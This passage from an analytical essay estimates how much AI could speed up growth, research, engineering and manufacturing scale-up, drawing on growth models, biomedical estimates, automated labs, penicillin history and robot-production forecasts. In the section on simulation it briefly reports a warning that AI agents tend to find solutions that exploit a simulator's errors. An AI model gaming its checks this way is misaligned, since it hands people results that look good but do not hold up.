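The calculation also assumes that workers replaced by AI do nothing afterwards, so the output of the other tasks stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out a similar limit for research, but lets people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. With an elasticity of one half and half of the tasks automated, its formula gives a fourfold increase, compared with a doubling if nobody moves. Letting workers move in the same way would raise the gain for Jones and Tonetti's cognitive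 tasks to about 78% at an elasticity of 0.3. That is too optimistic for the near future, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician, but the smaller figure, which assumes that nobody moves, is too pessimistic for the long run.

### How fast growth could accelerate

The set of automated tasks will not stay fixed, because automation can lead to more ideas that make further automation possible. Jones and Tonetti build a model with this feedback and set its parameters using US data since 1950. In their model, better machines raised productivity mainly by taking over more of the weak links. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with existing machines still improving.

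When the model continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than without the acceleration. In a second version, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer sector, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result is best understood as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. In his slides of May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives a higher growth figure of 13% in 2040 for the fast version, and concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

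The two versions differ so much because the remaining human tasks are automated at different rates. At the start, about 1.7% of them are automated each year in the historical version and 4% in the fast one. If these rates stayed constant, automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 41 years in the historical version and 17 in the fast one. The historical rate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate was half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

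Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% growth by 2040 because it expects robots capable of general human labour around the end of this decade. It argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the difficulty of replacing human labour will stop mattering and other constraints, such as energy, will limit growth instead. The prediction assumes that AI's rapid progress at mental tasks will extend to physical ones, but robot hardware may not improve as quickly.

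*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the model. In Jones and Tonetti's version, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, while in practice companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back. The same applies to lags. If a two-year safety test becomes the longest part of bringing a product to market, companies will profit most from shortening that test.

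Other models produce a much faster explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include two kinds of feedback: advances in one area of research help other areas, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if tasks are automated fast enough. Growth explodes under some conditions in both their model and Jones and Tonetti's, so the two disagree largely about speed.

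*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, treats slow automation as one of the better reasons to doubt that growth will become explosive. If world output rose ten-thousandfold evenly over 80 years, it would grow about 12% a year, which would not count as explosive. The review still judges slow automation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks and so has an especially large effect.

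The total speed-up also depends on which tasks AI automates. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth theory, conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a compatible result in a model where growth explodes once automation passes a threshold. Enough automation of production always crosses that threshold, because machines can then build more machines without being limited by the number of workers. These results partly support critics of the science-automation milestone, since they suggest that automated production is a better sign of rapid growth than automated science.

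Even fully automated research might accelerate more slowly than many models imply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if it kept responding to research effort as strongly as it has in the past and no other bottleneck appeared. Trammell argues that having to do some research steps in sequence could be such a bottleneck. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecast still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, growth rises but does not keep accelerating. Trammell adds that hardly anyone has measured how fast these methods improve.

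Lags would slow the feedback too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea makes machines more productive as soon as someone has it. If every idea instead took ten years to reach the factory, productivity over the next ten years would depend only on ideas people already have, so output could not become infinite in that decade or any later one. Growth could still become extremely fast, but each round of the feedback would include the delay. Historical data already partly reflect ordinary lags, so adding a full historical lag to the model would count part of the delay twice. A model in which ideas take effect immediately is still a better guide to a world where AI also does the engineering and adoption than to one where it does only the research.

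## Invention and engineering

The imaginary technology in the last section spent 18 of its 36 years in invention and engineering, and the example assumed that AI could do both ten times faster. Whether AI could speed them up that much depends on how researchers and engineers spend those years.

### From an idea to a working design

Turning an idea into a working design involves reading and theory, simulation, design, building prototypes, running experiments and interpreting results. People usually repeat these steps many times, and the speed of each depends on a different factor.

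*Reading and theory* are limited by how fast people can read and by whether anyone who knows two distant subjects notices a connection between them. AI has already removed much of this limit. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* cites PaperQA2, a system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in eight minutes, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. But reading helps only if someone has recorded the relevant facts, and scientists seldom publish failed experiments.

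Simulation depends on computing power and on how closely the equations match reality. Chemists can already simulate how a drug binds to a protein or how stable a battery electrolyte will be, and AI agents can set up such simulations quickly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that simulations are often crude and that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's errors. They recommend using simulation to filter out bad ideas before physical tests rather than to replace those tests.

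Design is nearly all mental work, so AI can produce far more designs than any engineering team. But engineers usually need a prototype to find out which designs will work.

Building prototypes involves waiting for parts, materials, machine time and other people. One protein-engineering project with AI-guided testing took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and that a laboratory running continuously might need only one or two weeks. By these estimates, most of the six months could be cut, even though the work was physical.

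*Running experiments* takes as long as the physical process multiplied by the number of experiments that must be done in sequence. Cells divide at their own rate, and a metal part needs millions of loads before it shows fatigue. A new method can sometimes shorten even the physical process. One automated platform for discovering materials cut the time for sintering (heating a powder until it fuses into a solid) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

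*Interpreting results* is partly calculation, which AI does very fast. An AI agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between two sets of samples, a task that takes specialist facilities 10 to 12 hours. Being sure what a result means is harder. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, announced 43 new ones. *Nature* later corrected their paper, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that A-Lab made compounds it had set out to make but did not clearly discover 43 materials new to science.

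### How much faster biomedical research could go

In the biomedical study, researchers, most of them at the Medical University of Vienna, tried to quantify these steps. They divided a project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication, and classed eight as cognitive and one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They then searched the literature up to March 2025 for figures on how much AI or automation had sped up any of these tasks, and found 20 in 16 publications.

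Many of the figures were below 3x, and most of the rest were above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. The researchers estimated that existing AI could provide a 2x gain on both kinds of task. For a future AI that works with little or no supervision, they chose 25x for physical tasks and 100x for cognitive ones.

To see how this would affect a whole project, they imagined one lasting 36 months, with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 of physical work that AI could speed up, and 3 of biological waiting that it could not. The table gives the project's new length in months.

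| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2x faster | Physical work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work at today's speed** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Cognitive work 2x faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Cognitive work 100x faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

An AI that thought a hundred times faster than people but left the laboratory unchanged would make the project about three times faster. Automating the laboratory as well would make the project ten times faster than it was originally, and the three months of waiting would then take up 83% of its duration.

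The large speed-ups are less certain than the arithmetic. They come from selected tasks under good conditions, and the comparisons often favor the machine. One robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, a speed-up of roughly 40x by the study's estimate that a person would need half a day for each. But the robot was only about four times faster than a team of ten chemists working in parallel, who would have needed about 34 days. On the other hand, the 2x estimate describes the AI of early 2025, which is now well behind the best systems. The researchers also left out changes in how people do research, such as replacing animal experiments with simulations or using AI to choose fewer, better experiments. Either could reduce the three months of waiting.

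The study lists four groups of limits:

- **Infrastructure:** automated laboratories are expensive, hard to connect to other systems and less flexible than people, and AI needs computing power and good data.
- **Biology and physics:** cells, animals and chemical reactions take time.
- **Institutions:** ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and peer review took 17 weeks in one study.
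- **Human oversight:** people may still have to set the direction, check quality and decide whether to trust the results.

Some of these times could be shortened. Reviewers spend only about six hours on each report, so most of those 17 weeks are spent waiting for busy people.

Eight senior biomedical researchers then judged the future speed-ups against projects they had led, which had lasted 72 months on average. Seven thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments. Seven thought 100x was too high for generating hypotheses, as did all seven who answered about experiment design. The researchers found large gains more believable for paperwork and writing. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

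Eight people are too few to settle much, and they know more from experience about laboratory work than about what future AI will be able to think of. Not all the delays they gave as fixed are fixed, either. One person mentioned an experiment that measures an effect three months after treatment, which more assistants could not speed up. But more clinics could shorten the delay another person described, taking blood from 200 people.

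### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of the same limits. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, applies the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input, to intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots, and some problems would similarly gain little from more intelligence. He names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

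He argues that these limits are tightest at first. Intelligence can't make an animal experiment run faster, but over several years it might lead to a test on cells that makes the experiment unnecessary. It can't settle a question in particle physics without data, but it could speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

Amodei's estimate for biology starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as gene editing, better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. First, the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Second, many could have come years earlier. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s,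 but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Third, most don't depend on one another, so many teams can work on them at once. He concludes that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. But he is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which over ten years is the same average rate. He therefore doubts that the first results could arrive so soon, though an enormous amount of research could go on at once.

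Hindsight weakens the argument from CRISPR, since a connection can seem obvious once somebody has made it. Researchers who make several major discoveries may have better laboratories and more money as well as more skill. The estimate also depends on AI doing nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or by instructing people.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones shows how much depends on that assumption. He models research as a set of tasks that hold each other back, and sets the strength of these bottlenecks at a level that corresponds to the elasticity of one half in the last section. An earlier study of hundreds of fields found bottlenecks of about this strength in the typical field, although it looked at differences between people on a team rather than between machines.

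In the United States and other rich countries, wages make up about two-thirds of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at all the tasks they do, and people still did a fraction *r* of the tasks they do now, the greatest possible speed-up for a given budget would be:

*maximum speed-up* = 1 / (⅔ × *r*)²

If AI takes over a quarter of today's human tasks, *r* is 0.75 and progress can be at most 4 times faster. The limit is 9 times faster if AI takes over half and 225 times faster if it takes over 90%. In this model, Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however capable the AI is. These limits are generous because they assume that centrifuges and telescopes, like the AI, are infinitely productive.

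### Fields where a computer can check the answer

The share of research that AI can take over varies between fields. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is mental. He thinks gains may be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

Mathematics doesn't require experiments. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again, waiting only for a computer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts AI's rapid progress in mathematics and physics with biology, where progress depends on experiments that take time and money.

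A computer can test a program within minutes, but the tests only cover what somebody thought to include. In AI research, testing an idea may also require training a model across many machines. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect copies of an AI researcher to work in parallel only as long as there is computing power for them, and say a shortage of it could slow the field down.

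In physical fields, when ideas become easier to generate, more of them can end up waiting for laboratory tests. AI can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to try making a crystal to find out whether it can exist and what it does. AI also can't avoid experiments by searching old data. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, hospital records can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. They expect faster progress in fields where computers can check results than in other fields.

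The most impressive achievements of automated science will tend to come first in the fields that need the fewest physical tests. This could easily mislead a forecaster, because the speed of those fields is weak evidence of how fast batteries or medicines will develop.

### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up trial and error in physical fields. In a "self-driving laboratory", a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. A good program considers how useful an experiment's result might be, how much new information it would provide, what the experiment would cost and what could go wrong.

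In one of the largest trials so far, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins outside living cells, using machinery taken from them. According to R&D World, the system designed, ran and analysed 36,000 experiments over six months and brought the cost of a standard test protein down to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this was 40% cheaper than the best earlier method, with 27% more protein per litre.

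This was engineering rather than discovery, since people already knew how to make the protein and wanted to make it more cheaply. It was also a favourable case, because nobody had to wait for cells to grow and the protein glows, which makes its quantity easy to measure. OpenAI's argument that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences fits this kind of work better than it fits a study of ageing in mice.

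Smaller trials show how AI responds when something goes wrong. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to achieve a chosen contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a liquid drop meets a surface. Partway through, it detected that the measurements had failed, corrected the problem and brought the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, still above the target range of 64° to 66°. Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a Google project in which an AI system found molecules that seemed to be better at recognising the protein myoglobin. A control experiment revealed that they didn't recognise it at all. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google still calls it a research prototype, and scientists check its plans and watch the robots.

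Other laboratories need similar help. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that run around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, while people remain on call for repairs. Mistakes also do more damage than they do on a screen, because a wrong command can break an instrument or waste a scarce material, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes. Each laboratory can do only what its equipment allows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that AI has automated parts of the experimental cycle with limited equipment, which falls short of a general scientist working unattended.

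Some systems go beyond tuning a known process. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist at the Swedish university. The robot finds open questions about baker's yeast, proposes experiments and uses the results to revise its knowledge. Yeast is a good place to start because it is cheap, safe and very well studied, but success with yeast doesn't show how soon a robot could do the same with human tissue or a jet engine.

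### The price of finishing sooner

Past development times were often longer than they had to be, because a firm can usually finish sooner by spending more but often decides that the extra speed isn't worth the money. Economists call this the time-cost trade-off.

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the classic work on the trade-off between a project's duration and its cost. He and his colleagues estimated this trade-off for 29 product innovations as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. At an elasticity of 2, for example, finishing a project 5% sooner would cost about 10% more. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971) examines what makes the elasticity high or low and how far firms overlapped the stages of a project. It also compares each project's actual duration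 with its most profitable one.

Some of the extra cost comes from overlapping, because work that starts early may be wasted, and some comes from trying several approaches at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analysed projects with many possible approaches, each with a small chance of success, and showed that trying more of them at once saves time at a rising cost.

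For example, suppose each approach takes a year to try and has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tries *n* approaches at a time has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of succeeding in any year, so it needs 1/(1 − 0.9ⁿ) years on average.

| Approaches tried at once | Average time (years) | Average number of trials paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
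| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50.3 |

Going from one approach to five saves more than seven years and requires about two extra trials, while going from 20 to 50 saves less than two months and requires more than 27 extra trials. Adding people to a single approach also has diminishing returns, as Brooks's law suggests, and newcomers need training.

Copied AI workers would avoid some of these costs because they need no recruitment and can start with everything the original knew. If most of the cost of a trial is engineers' time, cheap AI labour would make it sensible for a firm to try 50 approaches instead of five. Part of the historical lag came from firms choosing slower, cheaper schedules, and that part could shrink even if AI were no better at engineering than people.

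AI can also work faster than people. Amodei assumes systems that think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A manager in 1970 could hire ten more engineers but couldn't hire one who did a year's calculations in a week. Unlike extra staff, a faster worker shortens the steps that must be done in sequence, and does so without adding the coordination that a larger team needs.

Other limits would remain. Fifty prototypes cost about fifty times as much as one, whoever designs them, and if each test lasts a year, no number of copies can bring the average time below a year. Copies of one model may also produce similar ideas, and if 50 copies try only ten different approaches, the project will take as long as it would with ten copies that each tried a different one. Hurrying may raise costs most where the technology is newest. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied 20 projects that set up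 factories abroad using American technology, and found that saving time raised costs more steeply when nobody had used the technology commercially before.

### What automated engineering adds

The biomedical study's figures give a rough idea of how much automated engineering would matter. Suppose invention and engineering both had the same mix of thinking, laboratory work and waiting as the study's 36-month project. Full automation would then make each stage ten times faster, for a total of 19.8 years, as in the last section's example. If AI did the thinking in both stages a hundred times faster but people did the physical work at today's speed, the total would be about 24 years. If AI only doubled the speed of both the thinking and the physical work, the total would be nearly 28 years.

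Engineering may involve more waiting than biomedical research. If three of the ten engineering years were spent on endurance tests, speeding up the other seven tenfold would reduce the total to 3.7 years rather than one. A phone app needs almost no such tests, but a battery that must last twenty years needs lengthy ones unless researchers find a reliable way to age it faster.

Automated engineering would also speed up research. If Amodei is right that tools drive most progress in biology, an AI that can only do research would have to wait for people to build the next microscope. One that can also do engineering could design the microscope, write its control software and work out what to change when the first prototype fails.

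Automating engineering could have effects before AI automates science. Kline and Rosenberg argued that most innovation begins with a design that draws on existing knowledge, and Ginkgo's laboratory made protein more cheaply without any new biology. An AI that was mediocre at science but excellent at engineering could improve thousands of existing products this way.

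## Scale-up and manufacturing

A company with a finished design still needs a factory and has to learn to make the product reliably in volume. In the imaginary example, this stage took five of the 36 years, and AI could speed up half of that time. Whether half is realistic depends on how much of scale-up is problem-solving and how much is waiting for buildings, machines and materials.

### From pilot plant to full production

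Manufacturers usually begin with a pilot plant, a small version of the production line, because a process that works in a laboratory can fail in a larger vessel. A flask of fermenting broth loses heat through its sides, for example, but a large tank has much less surface for each litre and needs a cooling system. Engineers use the pilot plant to find conditions that give a good product every time and to try to raise the yield, the amount of usable product from a given quantity of material.

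The company then orders equipment, puts up a building and installs the production line. During the ramp-up, it raises output gradually while engineers fix faults that appear only at full speed. Its suppliers may have to go through the same steps to make enough parts.

| Step | What takes the time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant | Test runs, each as long as the process itself | The number of runs and the work between them |
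| Process control and yield | Finding out why some batches fail | Most of it, apart from the test batches |
| Equipment orders | The machine maker's queue and production time | The search for a substitute or a second-hand machine |
| Construction | Deliveries and building work | Planning, and the building work too if robots do it |
| Ramp-up | Training, and faults that appear only at full speed | Training and diagnosis |
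| Suppliers | The same steps at other companies | The same parts of each step |

Construction and equipment account for most of the minimum time needed to scale up manufacturing. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Binder, 2026) reports that standard machinery arrives within weeks but specialised machines can take more than a year. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more, although an American company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

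These differences suggest that much of the usual two years is not physically necessary. Permits and local opposition may explain part of it. Data centres that draw more than 300 megawatts also often take two or three years to complete, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. Chip plants can take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

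### Penicillin from 1928 to 1945

The history of penicillin is documented well enough to separate the time spent on scale-up from the time spent on the science and the years when hardly anyone was working on it. In September 1928, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture dish. American pharmacies began stocking penicillin in March 1945. The dates below come mainly from the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

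| Period | Main activity | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| September 1928 to 1939 | Failed attempts at purification, then very little | 10 years |
| 1939 to July 1941 | Purification, animal tests and first patients | 2 years |
| July 1941 to March 1944 | Scale-up, ending with a large deep-tank plant | 2 years 8 months |
| March 1944 to March 1945 | Rapid growth in output, under rationing | 1 year |

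Fleming's assistants could not isolate penicillin, which was unstable, and neither could Harold Raistrick, a biochemist in London. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, writes that Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked for it, but that interest in antibacterial drugs had faded by the early 1930s. The success of the sulfa drugs revived it. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, then found Fleming's 1929 paper. His laboratory already had the mould, because a previous professor had requested it for another purpose.

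An AI that read every paper might have made this connection years earlier. But the Oxford team purified penicillin partly with a new separation technique, which an earlier team would have had to invent or do without. Roots of Progress considers the gap of more than a decade normal because most potential inventors are busy with something else at any given time.

At Oxford, a shortage of penicillin soon held up the research. The team had to process up to 500 litres of mould filtrate a week to get enough for its tests, and it grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In 1940, the team showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. The first patient, a policeman treated in February 1941, improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died. The scientists needed larger trials to finish their work, and they could not run them until someone had begun to scale up production.

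Two of the Oxford researchers took the penicillin mould to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation. They arrived on 14 July 1941 and work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*. Researchers there soon raised the yield tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling. They also found a strain that grew throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface, and later found a better one on a mouldy melon from a local market.

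Deep tanks brought new problems. The mould needs air, but blowing air through corn-steep liquor produced so much foam that the drug company Squibb had to find an additive to suppress it. Engineers had to design new cooling and stirring systems, and purification could lose up to two-thirds of the penicillin.

Construction took much less time than solving these problems. Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn that already had refrigeration equipment and fitted it with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks (American Chemical Society, 2008). In *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*, Flavell-While reports that the conversion took four months and dates the opening to March 1943, but March 1944 fits better with national output, which rose sharply in early 1944.

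US penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, which is over eight doublings in two years. Better yields helped a great deal, as manufacturers went from one-litre flasks with yields below 1% to 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80–90%. Raising the yield from 1% to 80% doubles output more than six times without any extra tank space, although some of that improvement came before 1943.

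### What the war changed

The war put many more skilled people in universities, government laboratories and more than twenty companies to work on the problem. It also brought about changes that extra engineers could not have made.

Companies had good reasons to hesitate before investing in penicillin fermentation. Chemists might have found a way to synthesise penicillin, which would have made fermentation plants worthless. Pfizer also had to give up tanks it was using to make citric acid and vitamins at a profit. The US government reduced such risks for wartime industry. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, it paid for defence plants and tooling and left private companies to run them. *Crisis Innovation* adds that the government's wartime research office paid for prototypes and early manufacturing as well as research.

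The War Production Board, which directed American industry, allocated all the penicillin, so companies did not have to look for customers. It chose 21 companies from more than 175 and gave them first claim on construction materials. This mattered because the war had also made equipment so scarce that Pfizer's engineer John McKeen had to search the surrounding states for second-hand boilers.

Rival companies reported their results to a government committee, which could pass them on if the company that owned them agreed. *Alexander Fleming* credits an unprecedented exchange of technical information with speeding up manufacturing. Britain had the scientists who first purified penicillin, but air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials slowed its production. Gaynes reports that researchers in occupied France made only enough for about 30 patients. They were also cut off from American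 results, so it is unclear how much their output was limited by equipment and how much by expertise.

Pfizer also had a head start, because it had learned to grow mould in deep, aerated tanks while making citric acid between the wars. Bud (2011) describes a wider network of people who pioneered deep fermentation before the war. Anyone scaling up a completely new kind of process would have no such experience to draw on.

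Large numbers of AI engineers could speed up the search for better strains and the work on foam and cooling. They could also immediately share results between companies, if the owners agreed. But they could not guarantee that someone would buy all the output or give one factory priority for scarce steel.

### Learning curves

Manufacturers go on improving their methods after a factory opens. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright noted that the cost of aeroplanes fell in a regular way as companies built more of them. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses the standard formula:

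*c* = *c*₀ × (*z*₀ / *z*)ᵅ

Here *c* is the cost of one unit and *z* is cumulative output, the total number of units ever made. The starting values are *c*₀ and *z*₀, and *α* determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2⁻ᵅ, which economists call the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

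*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual explanation, which is that cumulative output measures experience, and experience leads to improvements. If this is right, progress would depend on physical production, and an AI could not get these savings by thinking alone. A company that has made 1,000 units has to make another 1,000 to double its cumulative output, while a company that has made a million has to make another million.

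But a learning curve does not prove that production causes the savings. If output grew and laboratory research cut costs, each by a fixed percentage every year, a graph of cost against cumulative output would still follow Wright's formula, even if nobody had learned anything in the factory. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that output usually grows smoothly enough to make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

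Penicillin's price fell from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, while annual output rose more than 6,000-fold. The price fell by about a third for each doubling of annual output. But much of the improvement came from better strains found in laboratories, and AI could have sped up that research without anyone making more penicillin. AI could also learn more from each batch than people do and share what it learned with every factory at once, though it would still need many batches to discover the rarer faults.

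### Counting the doublings

If a new product meets 0.1% of the need and will have a large effect when it meets 20%, output has to grow 200-fold, which takes about 7.6 doublings.

| Time for output to double | Years to go from 0.1% to 20% |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 15.3 |
| 1 year | 7.6 |
| 6 months | 3.8 |
| 3 months | 1.9 |

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) names solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as products that have doubled about every two years. At that rate, the growth from 0.1% to 20% would take about 15 years even if invention and engineering took no time. Penicillin output doubled about every three months between 1943 and 1945.

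The starting level also matters. A product that meets only 0.01% of the need has another 3.3 doublings to go, which adds more than six years if output doubles every two years. AI could therefore help by making it safe to open a larger first factory, as well as by making output double faster. If a factory takes two years to build, a company can double its output every six months only by starting several new factories before the earlier ones are running. Any design mistake would then be repeated in all of them.

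### How fast robot production is growing

Companies have to scale up the production of robots, but robots could also do the work of scaling up everything else. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months. Output of industrial robot arms, a much older product, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

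Denain and Rivière then consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compare this with past surges in demand. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber still took four years to become an industry, even with enormous government funding.

The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else buys any. Cameras, bearings and batteries are already plentiful. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million would be plausible.

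Making ten million robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Working around the clock, ten million robots could work as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, which is still few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. But the forecast assumes that people run the scale-up and that robots don't help to build more robots.

### The industrial explosion

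Hadshar and Davidson drop both assumptions. In their argument, robots build factories that make more robots. They call the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases.

In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earphones, and improves how their companies are organised. This needs no new robots. Forethought guesses that it could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The threefold figure comes from comparing the best companies with average ones. It may be too high, since the best companies may also have better equipment, which AI could not provide through advice alone.

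Robots then replace the human workers. One of Forethought's estimates of the initial doubling time starts from American manufacturers, which produce about half a dollar of value a year for each dollar of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to reproduce them if they made nothing else. Continuous operation and better management might reduce this to a year or less.

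The other method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human planning and management bring it back down to about one year. Forethought's final estimate for the real world is a few years, rather than months or decades.

In the last phase, very small machines double in number within days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows fast reproduction, but nobody knows how to build an industrial machine that reproduces that fast.

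Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) supports the one-year figure with much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into a tonne of metal. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast these industries could reproduce themselves if machines did the work and nobody invented anything new. Output would double about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If people consumed only half of the automated economy's output, it would double every 20 months.

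Construction slows this compounding, and a simplified equation shows by how much. Suppose each dollar of plant makes *r* dollars of new plant a year, and the new plant starts work *L* years after the materials go into it. The plant that starts work today then depends on how much plant existed *L* years ago, so the growth rate *g* satisfies:

*g* = *r* × exp(−*g* × *L*)

An *r* of 0.79 matches the rate in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* for an economy that runs its equipment nearly all the time. The table shows the doubling time in months at that rate, and the doubling time if machines were ten times as productive.

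| Wait before new plant starts work | *r* = 0.79 | *r* = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 22.2 | 8.1 |

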